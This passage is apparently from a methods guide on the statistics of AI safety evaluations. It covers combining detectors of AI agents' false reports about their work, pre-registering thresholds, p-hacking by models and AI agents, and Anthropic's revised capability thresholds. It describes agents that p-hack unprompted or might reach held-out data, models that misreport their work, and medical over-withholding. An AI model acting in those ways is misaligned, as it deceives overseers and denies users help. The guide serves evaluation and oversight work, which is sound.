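| All five fire, correlated scores | 1.1% | 29% | 27 |

If 5% of ordinary runs contain a false account, a flag from one marker raises the probability that a run contains one to about 34%. Flags from five markers raise it to 99.98% if their errors are independent, but only to 59% if their scores are correlated. Here, five correlated flags are almost three times as strong as one flag, measured by likelihood ratio, but they would not justify skipping the human review.

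The same mistake can occur when a tester combines p-values. Suppose each of the five markers has a one-sided p-value of 0.10. Stouffer's method converts each p-value to a z-score, adds the z-scores and divides by √5, giving a combined p-value of 0.002. If every pair of markers correlates at 0.8, the correct divisor is √21 and the combined p-value is 0.08, only slightly below the 0.10 from a single marker. Adjusting Stouffer's method with Nyholt's effective number of tests, 2.44, would give 0.023, which is still far too small because Nyholt's number does not measure the precision of a sum.

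In Cinar and Viechtbauer's simulations, Stouffer's method and the similar Fisher's method also produced too many false positives without an adjustment for correlation, and effective-number adjustments didn't fully correct this. Brown's method, which adjusts Fisher's for the correlation between each pair of tests, had an average false-positive rate close to 5%, and its rate varied least from gene to gene.

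Agreement between markers is more convincing when they have different sources of error. A judge that reads the report and a probe that reads the model's activations are less likely to share a false alarm than two judges from the same developer. But the tester can rarely confirm this from the data. With 160 controls and a false-alarm rate of 5%, each marker flags about eight controls, too few to show how often the markers flag the same ones. It is better to test "all five fire" as one combined rule on held-out controls, although supporting a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 control runs without a false alarm.

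### Merging or dropping markers

Averaging markers is useful when they measure the same thing with partly separate noise. Suppose the five markers have the same spread, each catches half of the false accounts at a 5% false-alarm rate, and their scores correlate at 0.8. Their average will catch about 56% at the same false-alarm rate, compared with 98% if their errors were independent. The tester has to decide whether a gain of six percentage points justifies running five markers. Averaging also leaves only one marker to test, which takes 59 clean control runs instead of 90.

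Adding a weaker marker to an average can make it worse at separating the two groups of runs. Suppose a second marker separates the groups 80% as well as the first, and the two markers' scores correlate at 0.8. The best weight for the second marker is then zero, and a plain average of the two separates the groups about 5% less well than the first marker alone. The tester should drop the weaker marker, especially if it is expensive. If the two markers separate the groups about equally well, the tester should keep the one that is cheaper or easier to check.

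Markers that catch different kinds of false account should stay separate. Phantom tests and changed stories, for example, might each be rare, and averaging their scores could hide a very high score on one when the other is ordinary. An any-marker rule with stricter cutoffs keeps both signals. The tester should make all these choices using the exploratory runs, before freezing the rule.

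## Pre-registering thresholds and reporting deviations

Freezing a rule protects against optimism only if the tester keeps to it, and readers usually can't tell from a report whether the tester moved the cutoff after seeing the results. Pre-registration lets them check the report against a dated record of the hypotheses, thresholds and analysis, which the tester makes before the confirmatory data exist or anyone has seen them. Most countries require pre-registration for clinical trials, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports that it is almost unknown in AI safety evaluation.

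### What a registration must fix

A registration should be precise enough that another team could run the test and reach the same verdict from the same data. The table shows what the tester in the invented example might register for the judge rating.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The marker flags fewer than 5% of honest runs and more than 10% of runs with a false account |
| Model version | Exact identifiers of the tested model, the copy trained to misreport and the judge |
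| Prompts and tools | Full text of all instructions, the tools the model may use and the limit on tokens |
| Attempts and scoring | One attempt per task; the judge reads each report once and rates it from 0 to 100 |
| Marker and cutoff | Judge rating above 90 (a rating of exactly 90 does not count) |
| Sample size and stopping rule | 153 control runs and 40 false accounts, all on different new tasks; nobody sees a rating until all the runs are complete |
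| Family of tests | One rule with two limits, both of which it must meet; results for the other four markers are exploratory |
| Exclusions | Runs that crash before the model writes a report, and runs that reviewers find to be of the wrong kind; the next task on a fixed list replaces each one. A missing rating counts as an error |
| Confirmed | At most 3 false alarms, and at least 8 of the 40 false accounts flagged |
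| Rejected | 13 or more false alarms, or no false account flagged |
| Unclear | Any other result; the tester does not use the marker, and the runs become exploratory data |

The limit of 3 false alarms in 153 control runs was calculated earlier for this sample size, and the other limits come from the same binomial bounds. With 13 false alarms, the lower bound on the false-alarm rate is just above 5%. If the marker flags 8 of 40 false accounts, the lower bound on its hit rate is just above 10%. A marker with a true false-alarm rate of 1% and a true hit rate of 30% would be confirmed about 88% of the time.

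Without a definition of "unclear", the tester would have to decide after the test whether 4 false alarms are a failure or a near success. People who want the marker to work will tend to call them a near success.

Excluding runs can do as much damage as moving the cutoff. A marker with a true false-alarm rate of exactly 5% has about a 5% chance of raising at most 3 false alarms in 153 runs. If the tester can find a reason to replace one run that raised a false alarm, the chance of ending with at most 3 rises to about 11%. Almost every log contains something odd enough to serve as a reason, so the reviewers should decide on exclusions before they see the ratings.

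Testers often describe scoring too loosely. In a study of six models on four safety benchmarks, Gringras found that changing questions from multiple choice to open-ended, along with the scoring method each format needs, moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Replacing the AI judge that identified refusals with a keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Testers who plan to count refusals must therefore also register how they will identify them.

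### PREP-Eval

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a standard six-phase procedure for planning, registering and reporting AI evaluations. The procedure is mainly for small and medium-sized teams and is modelled on CRISP-DM, a 1990s procedure for data-mining projects.

| Phase | Main work | What the team records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | State the purpose, the system to test and the criteria for success | Goals, resources and risks |
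| 2. Evaluation design | Choose the methods and specify the analysis | Reasons for each choice |
| 3. Project plan | Write the plan and collect comments | Registration of everything so far (step 3.2) |
| 4. Data collection | Run pilots, then the full evaluation | Changes that the pilots prompted |
| 5. Data analysis | Explore the data, then carry out the planned analysis | Changes that the exploration prompted |
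| 6. Conclusions and review | Interpret the results and decide what to do next | Final report, with every deviation and its reason (step 6.4) |

Teams can make the registration public or share it only with a review board or another trusted party. They may return to an earlier phase at any time. They can also make a quick pass through the first three phases, register the plan, revise it after comments and then begin the full evaluation.

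Carro and colleagues filled in the procedure for several existing studies, including a 2023 study in which Casper and colleagues searched for prompts that would make GPT-3 state falsehoods. The filled-in plan gives a target of more than 70% false statements, and the study reached 74%. But nobody had registered a plan, so a reader can't tell whether the target was set before the result was known.

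The procedure is too permissive in two ways for confirming a threshold. It puts pilots after registration, and it lets the team change the analysis or the rules for excluding runs after a first look at the full data. The team must document such changes, but documenting them doesn't make the p-value valid. A tester who changes the exclusions after looking at 153 control runs has fitted the rule to those runs. It is safer to finish the pilots on exploratory data, then register, and treat any analysis changed after the first look as exploratory.

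Carro and colleagues advise against using the procedure for purely exploratory work, routine evaluations with settled methods, or work on very short deadlines. The last exception is awkward because tests run just before a model's release often have short deadlines and serious consequences. A tester with only two days can still register a one-page table like the one above.

### What registries and hashes prove about timing

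A public registry, such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, stores a dated copy of the plan, so readers can see that the plan existed on that date and has not changed since. The tester can usually keep the plan private for a time.

A tester can also compute a cryptographic hash of the plan and publish only the hash. When the tester releases the plan, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. This suits safety tests whose details would help an attacker, or whose questions might end up in a model's training data. The tester should add a long string of random characters to the plan before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who guesses the wording of a short plan could hash it with every possible cutoff from 0 to 100 and see which version matches.

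The hash contains no date, so the evidence of timing comes from whoever publishes it. It should therefore appear somewhere the tester can't alter later. A hash in the tester's own folder doesn't show outsiders when it was made, because the tester could have computed it after seeing the results. Dates in a private Git repository don't show this either, because the person making each commit can set its date.

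| Record | Plan existed by a known date | Readers can see plans that failed | Details stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in a public registry | Yes | Yes, if they search for them | No |
| Hidden plan in a registry | Yes, once released | Only if the registry later opens all plans | For a time |
| Published hash | Yes, once the tester releases the file | No | As long as the tester wishes |
| File or hash kept by the tester | No | No | Yes |

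A tester can register many hidden plans and reveal only the one that succeeded. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and that OSF makes plans public after an embargo. A published hash has no such protection unless an outside body keeps a numbered list of every hash the tester submits.

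None of these records shows that the tester hadn't already seen the data. This matters less in a clinical trial, because results take months and other people can confirm when the trial began. A released AI model answers within seconds, so a tester can secretly run the whole experiment, keep the version that worked and then register it as a prediction.

### Registering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it with precise criteria for which future models are eligible, and then runs it on the first eligible model that any developer releases, so nobody can have tuned the procedure to that model.

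Researchers who use language models to label data can reword the prompt or change the settings until the labels support the conclusion they want. This is a form of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Thomas and colleagues tested whether p-hacked results carry over from one model to the next, using 20 models from four developers and 11 configurations of prompts and settings.

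The study used two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, the model labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. These reviews predate widely available language models, so the true share of AI reviews should be zero. In the other, the model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half of the pairs. A result counted as manipulated if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

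| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated results with a later model to test | 23 | 44 |
| Did not carry over to the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| Manipulated results as a share of all valid results | 12% | 24% |

The last row, counted from the study's published results, is a baseline for the other figures. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the next, about 88% of the manipulated review results and 76% of the manipulated diary results would have failed to carry over. The actual diary figure is close to 76%, so a manipulated diary result on one model barely predicted the result on the next. The review results carried over about twice as often as unrelated results would have. For example, one prompt that presented ten reviews at a time reached 3% on Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 3% on Claude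 Opus 4.6 and 13% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Many of the diary results were probably luck. A model that guessed at random would choose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that a one-sided test becomes significant only at 59%, and just two of the 44 results reached that rate. They deliberately set the lower threshold to detect small shifts. A lucky result would also tend to disappear on new diaries with the same model, so this task provides little evidence about the special value of testing on a new model.

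Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment, on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model was xAI's Grok 4.20, released six days later. Of the seven configurations that had produced manipulated results on the previous model, GPT 5.4, six failed to do so on Grok 4.20. This agrees with the earlier results but adds little precision, since the 95% interval for six out of seven is about 42% to 99.6% even if the seven are independent, and all seven come from the same pair of models.

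The one departure from the plan's list of models was the use of GPT 5.4, which had come out shortly before the registration and wasn't on the list of pilot models. This doesn't change the conclusion, because with GPT 5.3, the last model on the list, the comparison would have had five manipulated results, and none of them carried over.

A dishonest researcher could register the configuration that looks most likely to carry over to the next model. Thomas and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, choosing either the configuration with the highest score on the latest model or the one that had worked most often so far. At least 60% of the manipulated results failed on the next model. When they considered each developer's models separately, at least 50% failed, though the numbers were small. When they added real effects to the diary data, measurements with the next model detected them about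 as often as second measurements with the same model.

Using a newer model without registering would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration still produced a manipulated result with at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher free to search could have found one.

### When the verdict concerns one particular model

A researcher who can use any good model doesn't have to wait long for the next one. On a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the next eligible model was 14.5 days away on average, with a median of 10.3. The wait is longer for someone who needs a model from a particular developer, and would have averaged about 28 days for the Anthropic models in the study.

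For an evaluator who must decide whether a particular model is safe to release, a bigger problem than the delay is that results from the next model may not apply to the current one. The current model may be dangerous even if the next one passes, and a marker that fails on the next model may still work on the current one.

The method does fit if the evaluator registers before getting access to the model. A developer can register the test while the model is still in training, and a government institute can register before the developer sends it the model. In both cases, "the next model" is the one the evaluator has to judge. The evaluator should record in the registration who had access to which versions and when, since developers often test many versions during training.

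Once the evaluator has access to the model, new tasks offer better protection than a new model. Someone outside the team can write the confirmatory tasks, or withhold them until the evaluator has registered the plan. The evaluator may have queried the model thousands of times by then, but those queries count as exploration because none of them used the confirmatory tasks.

A tester can also use the next-model method to choose the judge instead of the model under test. In the invented example, the tester could register that the first eligible model released afterwards will rate the reports. Nobody could then have tuned the instructions to that judge. But a cutoff of 90 might be stricter or more lenient with the new judge, because some judges rate more harshly than others. The tester would therefore have to register a procedure for resetting the cutoff on exploratory runs instead of registering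 the number 90.

### Deviations in two registered studies

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether language models withhold medical information that a user needs. Six models answered 60 clinical scenarios, and an AI judge scored each answer's omissions from 0 (a workable solution) to 4 (no help). In 22 matched pairs of scenarios, a patient asked in one version and a doctor in the other. Gringras registered eight hypotheses on OSF and reported several departures from the plan.

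| | Registered | Done | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot data | Leave out of the main analysis | 540 of the 785 main scores came from a pilot | Hard to separate from other differences |
| System prompt | None | A sentence telling the model to be a helpful assistant | Unknown |
| Test for omissions in each model | Average by scenario and leave out empty answers | Analysed single answers and gave empty ones the worst score | All six models met the criterion, compared with five under the registered analysis |

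Reusing pilot data is the most serious departure, because it can bring back the optimistic bias that new data should remove. Gringras had also used pilots to choose the scenarios, keeping only those that triggered safety-related caution in at least four models. The main finding has some other support. In the main analysis, omissions were 0.38 points worse for patients than for doctors. When a different AI judge scored other responses, the gap was 0.22 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.36).

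The rule on empty answers reversed the direction of GPT-5.2's result. In the main run, GPT-5.2 returned no text for a third of the doctors' questions, nearly always after reaching the limit on output length, but it returned text for all of the patients' questions. If empty answers receive the worst score, GPT-5.2 appears to treat patients better than doctors, with a gap of −0.52. The registered rule excludes empty answers, which changes the gap to +0.41, in the doctors' favor. Without a registered rule, a researcher could have reported either result and defended the choice.

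One registered hypothesis had two criteria, and the results met only one of them. For scenarios in which caution is correct, the plan set a target of at most 1.0 for average omissions and a decision rule that the upper confidence bound be at most 1.5. The average was 1.15 and the bound was 1.37. Gringras reports both figures and classes the hypothesis as supported. That is reasonable because the plan called the second criterion the decision rule, but a registration should use only one criterion for each verdict.

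Gringras's study of scaffolds (software that runs a model through several steps or divides its task into parts) departed from its plan for a different reason. The plan included questions meant to measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but Gringras later realised that they tested factual recall. Gringras registered new sycophancy questions in an addendum and kept the original ones as a comparison task without safety content. This is a good way to correct a mistake because readers can see the old test, the new test and the reason for the change.

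The main results then suggested that one scaffold lowered safety scores because it removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. To investigate, Gringras fixed the design of a 4,400-evaluation experiment before running it, but did not register the design. The paper labels this experiment exploratory throughout, which is appropriate because readers have only the researcher's word for when the design became final.

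The scaffolding plan also registered a margin for small effects, treating changes within 2 percentage points as equivalent to no change. Two of the scaffolds lowered measured safety by 0.8 points on average, which was statistically significant because the study was so large. Under the registered margin, both counted as equivalent to no change. Without it, a researcher could have reported the same numbers as evidence that scaffolds make models less safe.

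### Experiments run by AI agents

AI agents can now design and run experiments with little human help. Thomas and colleagues cite research in which such systems often p-hack without being told to. The risk grows with the number of analyses an agent can try, and a person who reads only its final report won't see the failed analyses.

Thomas and colleagues propose that an agent should commit to its procedure and the eligible models before the confirmatory model is available. A tester evaluating a particular model can apply the same idea to the data. The software that runs the agent would keep the held-out runs where the agent can't read them, and release them only after an outside registry has accepted the plan. It would also record every analysis the agent tries. This would be easier to enforce on an agent than on people, whose informal exploration rarely leaves a complete record. But it works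 only if the agent can't reach the held-out files another way, so the tester shouldn't rely on telling it not to look.

The registration should name the agent's model version and include its instructions, since both affect which analyses it runs. A person should approve the verdict rules, because an agent instructed to find a working marker has the same reason to choose lenient rules as a researcher who hopes to find one.

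### Objections to pre-registration

Critics say that registration is rigid and takes too much work before a project has shown any promise. Carro and colleagues reply that registration allows exploration and changes as long as the report explains them, and that planning early can prevent expensive mistakes, such as collecting too little data for the analysis. Their answer to the objection about work is convincing for a confirmatory test, because the tester has to choose a cutoff and sample size anyway.

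A tester may depart from the plan, but if the departure could affect the verdict, the result usually no longer counts as confirmatory. If the judge's developer withdraws it halfway through the 153 runs, the tester can't simply switch to another judge and report "confirmed". Plans can allow for foreseeable problems like this by naming a replacement or requiring a new registration. When a departure is unavoidable, the tester should report the registered analysis beside the new one wherever both are possible, as Gringras does for the test of omissions.

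Vague plans are a more serious problem. If a registration leaves open three cutoffs, two ways of handling missing ratings and two scoring methods, the tester can choose among 12 analyses and still claim to have followed the plan. The best remedy is to register the analysis as a computer program, after running it on invented data to check that it always produces a verdict. Outside reviewers can also help. Carro and colleagues note that if reviewers can require even small changes to a plan, a team will find it harder to register a study it has already finished.

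Registration is evidence only about timing, though readers may also take it as a mark of quality. *IatroBench* registered a test of whether models with more safety training have larger gaps between patients and doctors. The test included only five models, so only a nearly perfect correlation could have been significant. The paper's results also depend heavily on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gap, 0.65, when it was the judge itself, but a gap of only 0.06 under the other judge. Llama 4's gap was 0.38 when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge and 0.83 under the other judge. Registering the choice of judge in advance could not show which judge was right.

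Registration makes such weaknesses easier to find because a reader can compare the plan with the report, but it gives no protection if nobody does so. Testers should therefore publish the plan with the results and list every difference. Readers should treat a result as unregistered if neither they nor an independent reviewer can see the plan.

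## When a threshold set in advance is crossed, revised or dropped

A registration fixes the threshold for one test, but a developer can change it before the next test or stop using the test. In 2026, Anthropic moved the threshold for a virology trial, retired tests whose thresholds Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed, and reworded two of the capability levels that its tests assess. The company's documents describe these changes in enough detail to check whether they affected any verdict.

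### The revised virology threshold

In the virology trial, PhD-level experts use a model to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus, and their score includes the number of critical failures, out of a possible 18. Fewer failures mean the model helped more. Anthropic had said in advance that an average below 4.5 failures (25%) would be an important signal of increasing capability. It lowered this threshold to 1.8 (10%) in the Opus 4.6 system card.

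The new threshold is harder to reach, which makes it easier to conclude that a model lacks the capability. The change didn't affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, because the experts who used that model averaged 6.6 failures, above both thresholds. The average with Opus 4.5 was 5.6 failures, also above both thresholds but only 1.1 above the old one.

The choice of threshold did matter for a later model. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, participants who used that model averaged 4.3 failures, which would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. It would have crossed the old threshold by only 0.2 failures, a margin that could easily be chance, so the warning would have been weak.

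Anthropic made the change after analyzing the threshold further and consulting experts. It considers 1.8 more representative of the difficulties people face in turning a complex protocol into laboratory work. A rough calculation supports this. If the 18 failures are equally likely and independent, someone who averages 4.5 failures will write a protocol with none 0.6% of the time, compared with 15% for someone who averages 1.8. *Section 2* reports that nobody in the Mythos Preview trial produced a complete protocol.

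But Anthropic had described the old threshold as a signal of increasing capability, which should appear before people can write a working protocol. The company could have kept 4.5 as an alert threshold and added 1.8 as the level of concern. It could also count flawless protocols, which an average can hide. If nine people's protocols have five failures each and a tenth person's has none, the average is 4.5 and neither threshold is triggered.

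The card doesn't state whether Anthropic chose 1.8 before or after seeing the Opus 4.6 results. The time limit also varied between 2 and 4 days from round to round, and 1.8 is probably easier to reach with more time, so the tester should register the time limit together with the threshold.

### The creative-biology trial

Anthropic's creative-biology trial compared 20 biologists with and without the model. Participants had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on novel biological workflows. Anthropic had registered a criterion that required both a significant difference between the groups and full success by at least some participants.

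The card's text reports no significance test for the roughly twofold difference in scores. The second part of the criterion failed because no plan won broad approval from the graders, so the overall verdict is "not met" regardless of what a test would show.

The two-part criterion makes a miss more likely, especially in a small trial. If ten people had the model and none succeeded, the true success rate for such people could still be as high as 26%. With ten people in each group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot help an expert succeed.

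The card also doesn't define full success in numbers. If two of five graders had thought a plan would work, Anthropic would have had to decide afterwards whether that was enough. A better registration would state the score a plan needs and how many graders must give it.

### Saturated AI research tests

Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 for this ability with two suites of automated tasks. Higher scores in the table are better, except for forecasting, where lower is better.

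| Task | Threshold | Opus 4.6 | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100-fold | 190-fold with standard software, 427-fold with experimental software | Yes |
| Forecasting, medium version | Error of 5.8 | 5.76 | Yes, in one trial |
| Forecasting, hard version | Error of 5.3 | 5.86 | No |
| Writing software that helps a weaker model | 0.9 | 0.975 | Yes |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | 34-fold | Yes |
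| Training a four-legged robot | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 in two versions | Yes |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests | 90% | 65.83% | No |
| Second suite, combined score | 0.6 | 0.6124 | Yes |

In its summary of the results, Anthropic compares the 427-fold speedup with a 300-fold threshold instead of the formal 100-fold threshold. Opus 4.6 crossed the formal threshold with both setups but reached 300-fold only with the experimental one.

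Anthropic concluded that most of the automated tests were saturated and that it would probably stop using them. All of them were rule-out tests, so a high score meant only that the test could no longer rule out that the model could replace a researcher, not that the model could do so. This reasoning is valid, but if a developer drops each rule-out test once a model crosses its threshold, the only tests left will be those with reassuring results. To prevent this, the developer should decide in advance what it will do when a model crosses a threshold, such as strengthening safeguards until other evidence rules the capability out.

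The card is unclear about how much these tests counted. Anthropic calls the first suite "load-bearing" for the AI R&D-4 assessment in one passage, but writes in another that it doesn't use automated evaluations to rule out that level of capability. It also writes that the model crossed every threshold in the first suite except the one for forecasting. But the model also scored well below the threshold on the complex compiler tests, which was some remaining evidence against the capability.

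### The staff survey

With most of the automated tests saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether the model, given better tools, was more than 50% likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic set no threshold for the answers in advance. It expected only that a model at the AI R&D-4 level would receive many positive answers across most or all areas of the company's work.

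The first answers were 11 "unlikely", 3 "likely" and 2 "already possible". Several of the five people who gave positive answers contradicted them elsewhere. For example, some thought the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or reported that it had made them only slightly more productive. When Anthropic contacted all five, each either had misunderstood the threshold or became more pessimistic, so the number of positive answers fell to 0 of 16.

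The contradictions were a good reason to ask again, but people who answered "unlikely" could have misunderstood the question too. Some employees may also have found it hard to defend a positive answer when their employer asked about it.

If the 16 were a random sample of staff, the original count would be compatible with 11% to 59% of all staff answering positively, and the revised count with up to 17%. Without a threshold set in advance, nobody can tell whether Anthropic would have treated 5 of 16 as "many".

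The sample also changed. Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of Claude, while this one deliberately included people in general research and infrastructure. Anthropic argues that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but that people who rarely use a model can't judge it well. The median estimate of the productivity gain from Opus 4.6 was 100%, lower than in earlier surveys, and the new sample could explain the drop.

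Anthropic's data on its own use of Opus 4.6 also supports the verdict, because the model failed a significant number of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. The verdict had little practical effect. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required a security standard that Anthropic already applied, and a written case for how it had contained the risks from a model with harmful goals. Anthropic still published the sabotage risk report it had promised for such models.

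### From binary thresholds to overall risk

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed Anthropic to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic could deploy it only with the required safeguards in place and after a follow-up assessment.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold required, and the best tests changed too often for the company's board to approve them in advance. The same update removed a fixed sixfold safety buffer because the science of evaluation could not support such a precise figure.

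Anthropic also disclosed at the time that it had not fully followed its first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left basic techniques out of some tests, and replaced its autonomy tasks without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage may have required an update. The company decided it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of whether it followed them.

The larger change came with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the same month as the Opus 4.6 card. Anthropic kept a list of capability thresholds but dropped its commitment to apply specific safeguards at each one regardless of what other developers do. The list no longer includes the automation of an entry-level researcher, but it has entries for AI systems that could carry out serious sabotage and for systems that could automate or dramatically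 accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it.

The system cards since then combine several kinds of verdict:

- In May, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond its most capable model.
- In June, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Sonnet 5 (the risk that the model itself acts on harmful goals) as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models.
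- In July, Anthropic also rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low, and found that the model did not cross the threshold for automated AI research.
- In September, Anthropic presented the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its most capable yet, and gave separate verdicts on the two weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2.

Anthropic has therefore added overall judgements while keeping binary thresholds. A graded judgement can show changes that don't appear in a binary verdict, such as the rise in risk from earlier Sonnet models to Sonnet 5. But unless the developer defines in advance what separates "very low" from "low", no result can clearly contradict the rating. A verdict based on comparison with a reference model is only as reliable as the assessment of that model, and such a comparison isn't possible for a model more capable than all earlier ones.

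### Two reworded capability thresholds

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which the system cards call CB-2. The table compares the wording in versions 3.0 and 3.4.

| | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help threat actors | Functionally substitute for scarce human expertise |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team that would otherwise need one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
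| Potential harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The new threshold is harder to cross in that a model must be able to replace a leading specialist, not just greatly speed up an expert team's work. It is easier to cross in that the weapon need only be about as harmful as COVID-19, rather than far worse. A model could therefore cross either threshold without crossing the other. Anthropic explains the change only by saying that the new version should "better track the threat model of concern". In September it judged that Fable 5.1 could not replace the rare experts, but that doesn't establish whether the model crossed the old threshold.

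Anthropic also reworded the threshold for automated AI research twice. Version 3.0 applied it to a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, because doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress.

In July, Anthropic settled a harder case, in which AI tools only make up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might simply continue, and the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI capabilities used to improve by 16 points a year, and that other sources of progress now contribute only 8. If AI tools add another 8, they have doubled the pace compared with a world without them, but the overall pace hasn't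 changed. The decision is reasonable, but it means that AI could be responsible for half of all progress without triggering the threshold.

The definition also determines when other duties apply. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if it covers a model that has crossed this threshold and its public version omits important information. The company could postpone that review by making the threshold harder to cross. As a safeguard, the board must approve every change to the policy in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April, the trust has also been able to request an outside review itself.

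### Arguments about the change

Anthropic gives two main reasons for version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a future threshold. It also argues that one developer's pause might make the world less safe if competitors with weaker protections continued. Anthropic's announcement (2026) presents the new measures as a way to increase transparency and accountability. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. But it acknowledges that people could easily have understood the old policy as binding.

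GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the Risk Reports and argues that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment a company won't keep. It also warns that the reports still rely largely on the company's own account, and that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision to release that model but thought that Anthropic's process was breaking down and would not reliably lead to the right decision on Opus 5. Anthropic had changed the process by the time it released Opus 5, so its verdict on that model doesn't directly test that prediction.

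The news site gentic.news argues that thresholds set at the final stage of a danger bias verdicts towards "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels. The argument is plausible, because a developer can rarely prove that a model could replace a world-leading weapons specialist until the model is very capable. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible for automated research.

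Anthropic's point about the limits of current tests is a good reason to revise a threshold whose test measures the wrong thing, but a weaker reason to have no numerical thresholds. A developer could still use fixed numbers to trigger an investigation or an outside review, and leave the final verdict to judgement.

### What makes a revision legitimate

A developer that finds a mistake in a threshold should correct it, but readers need a way to tell a correction from an attempt to avoid an unwelcome result. These cases suggest four requirements.

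A developer that revises a threshold should date the revision and state whether anyone had already seen results it could affect. Anthropic's policy changelog gives exact dates, but the Opus 4.6 card doesn't show whether the new virology threshold came before the results.

A developer that changes a threshold should also give a specific reason that outsiders can check. "Consultation with experts" is hard to assess without the experts' analysis. The reason should concern the capability or the harm, and ideally it would apply whichever way the threshold moved. For example, a developer that rechecks surprising answers should do so whether they are alarming or reassuring.

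As long as the old test can still be run, the developer should report the result under both the old and new thresholds so that readers can see whether the revision changed the verdict. This takes almost no extra work once the test is complete.

Finally, the developer should test the revised threshold on new data, as with any threshold chosen after seeing a result. Some revisions depend on a factual claim that needs its own test. To check whether 1.8 critical failures is the right number, for instance, researchers could give laboratory workers harmless protocols with known numbers of failures and record how often the workers succeed.

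| Revision | Date | Reason | Old and new results | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology threshold | Month of the card; order relative to the results unclear | Brief | Readers can compare 6.6 with both thresholds | The Mythos Preview trial |
| Staff survey count | After the first answers | Contradictory answers | Both counts published | None; the same people answered again |
| CB-2 wording | 26 May 2026 | One phrase | The Fable 5.1 verdict answers the new question | Later models |
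| Automated research wording | 8 July 2026 | Detailed | The Opus 5 verdict uses the new policy | Later models |

In the invented example, suppose the judge rating raises 6 false alarms in the 153 registered control runs and meets its registered limit on misses. The upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 7.6%, so the verdict under the registered limit of 5% is "unclear". The team then hires more reviewers, so it can now accept a rate of 10%. The tester should report that the result is unclear at 5% and that the rating appears to meet the new limit, give the date of the change, and state that the change came after the result. To confirm the rating at 10%, the tester could register a new test with 76 fresh control runs and at most 3 false alarms.
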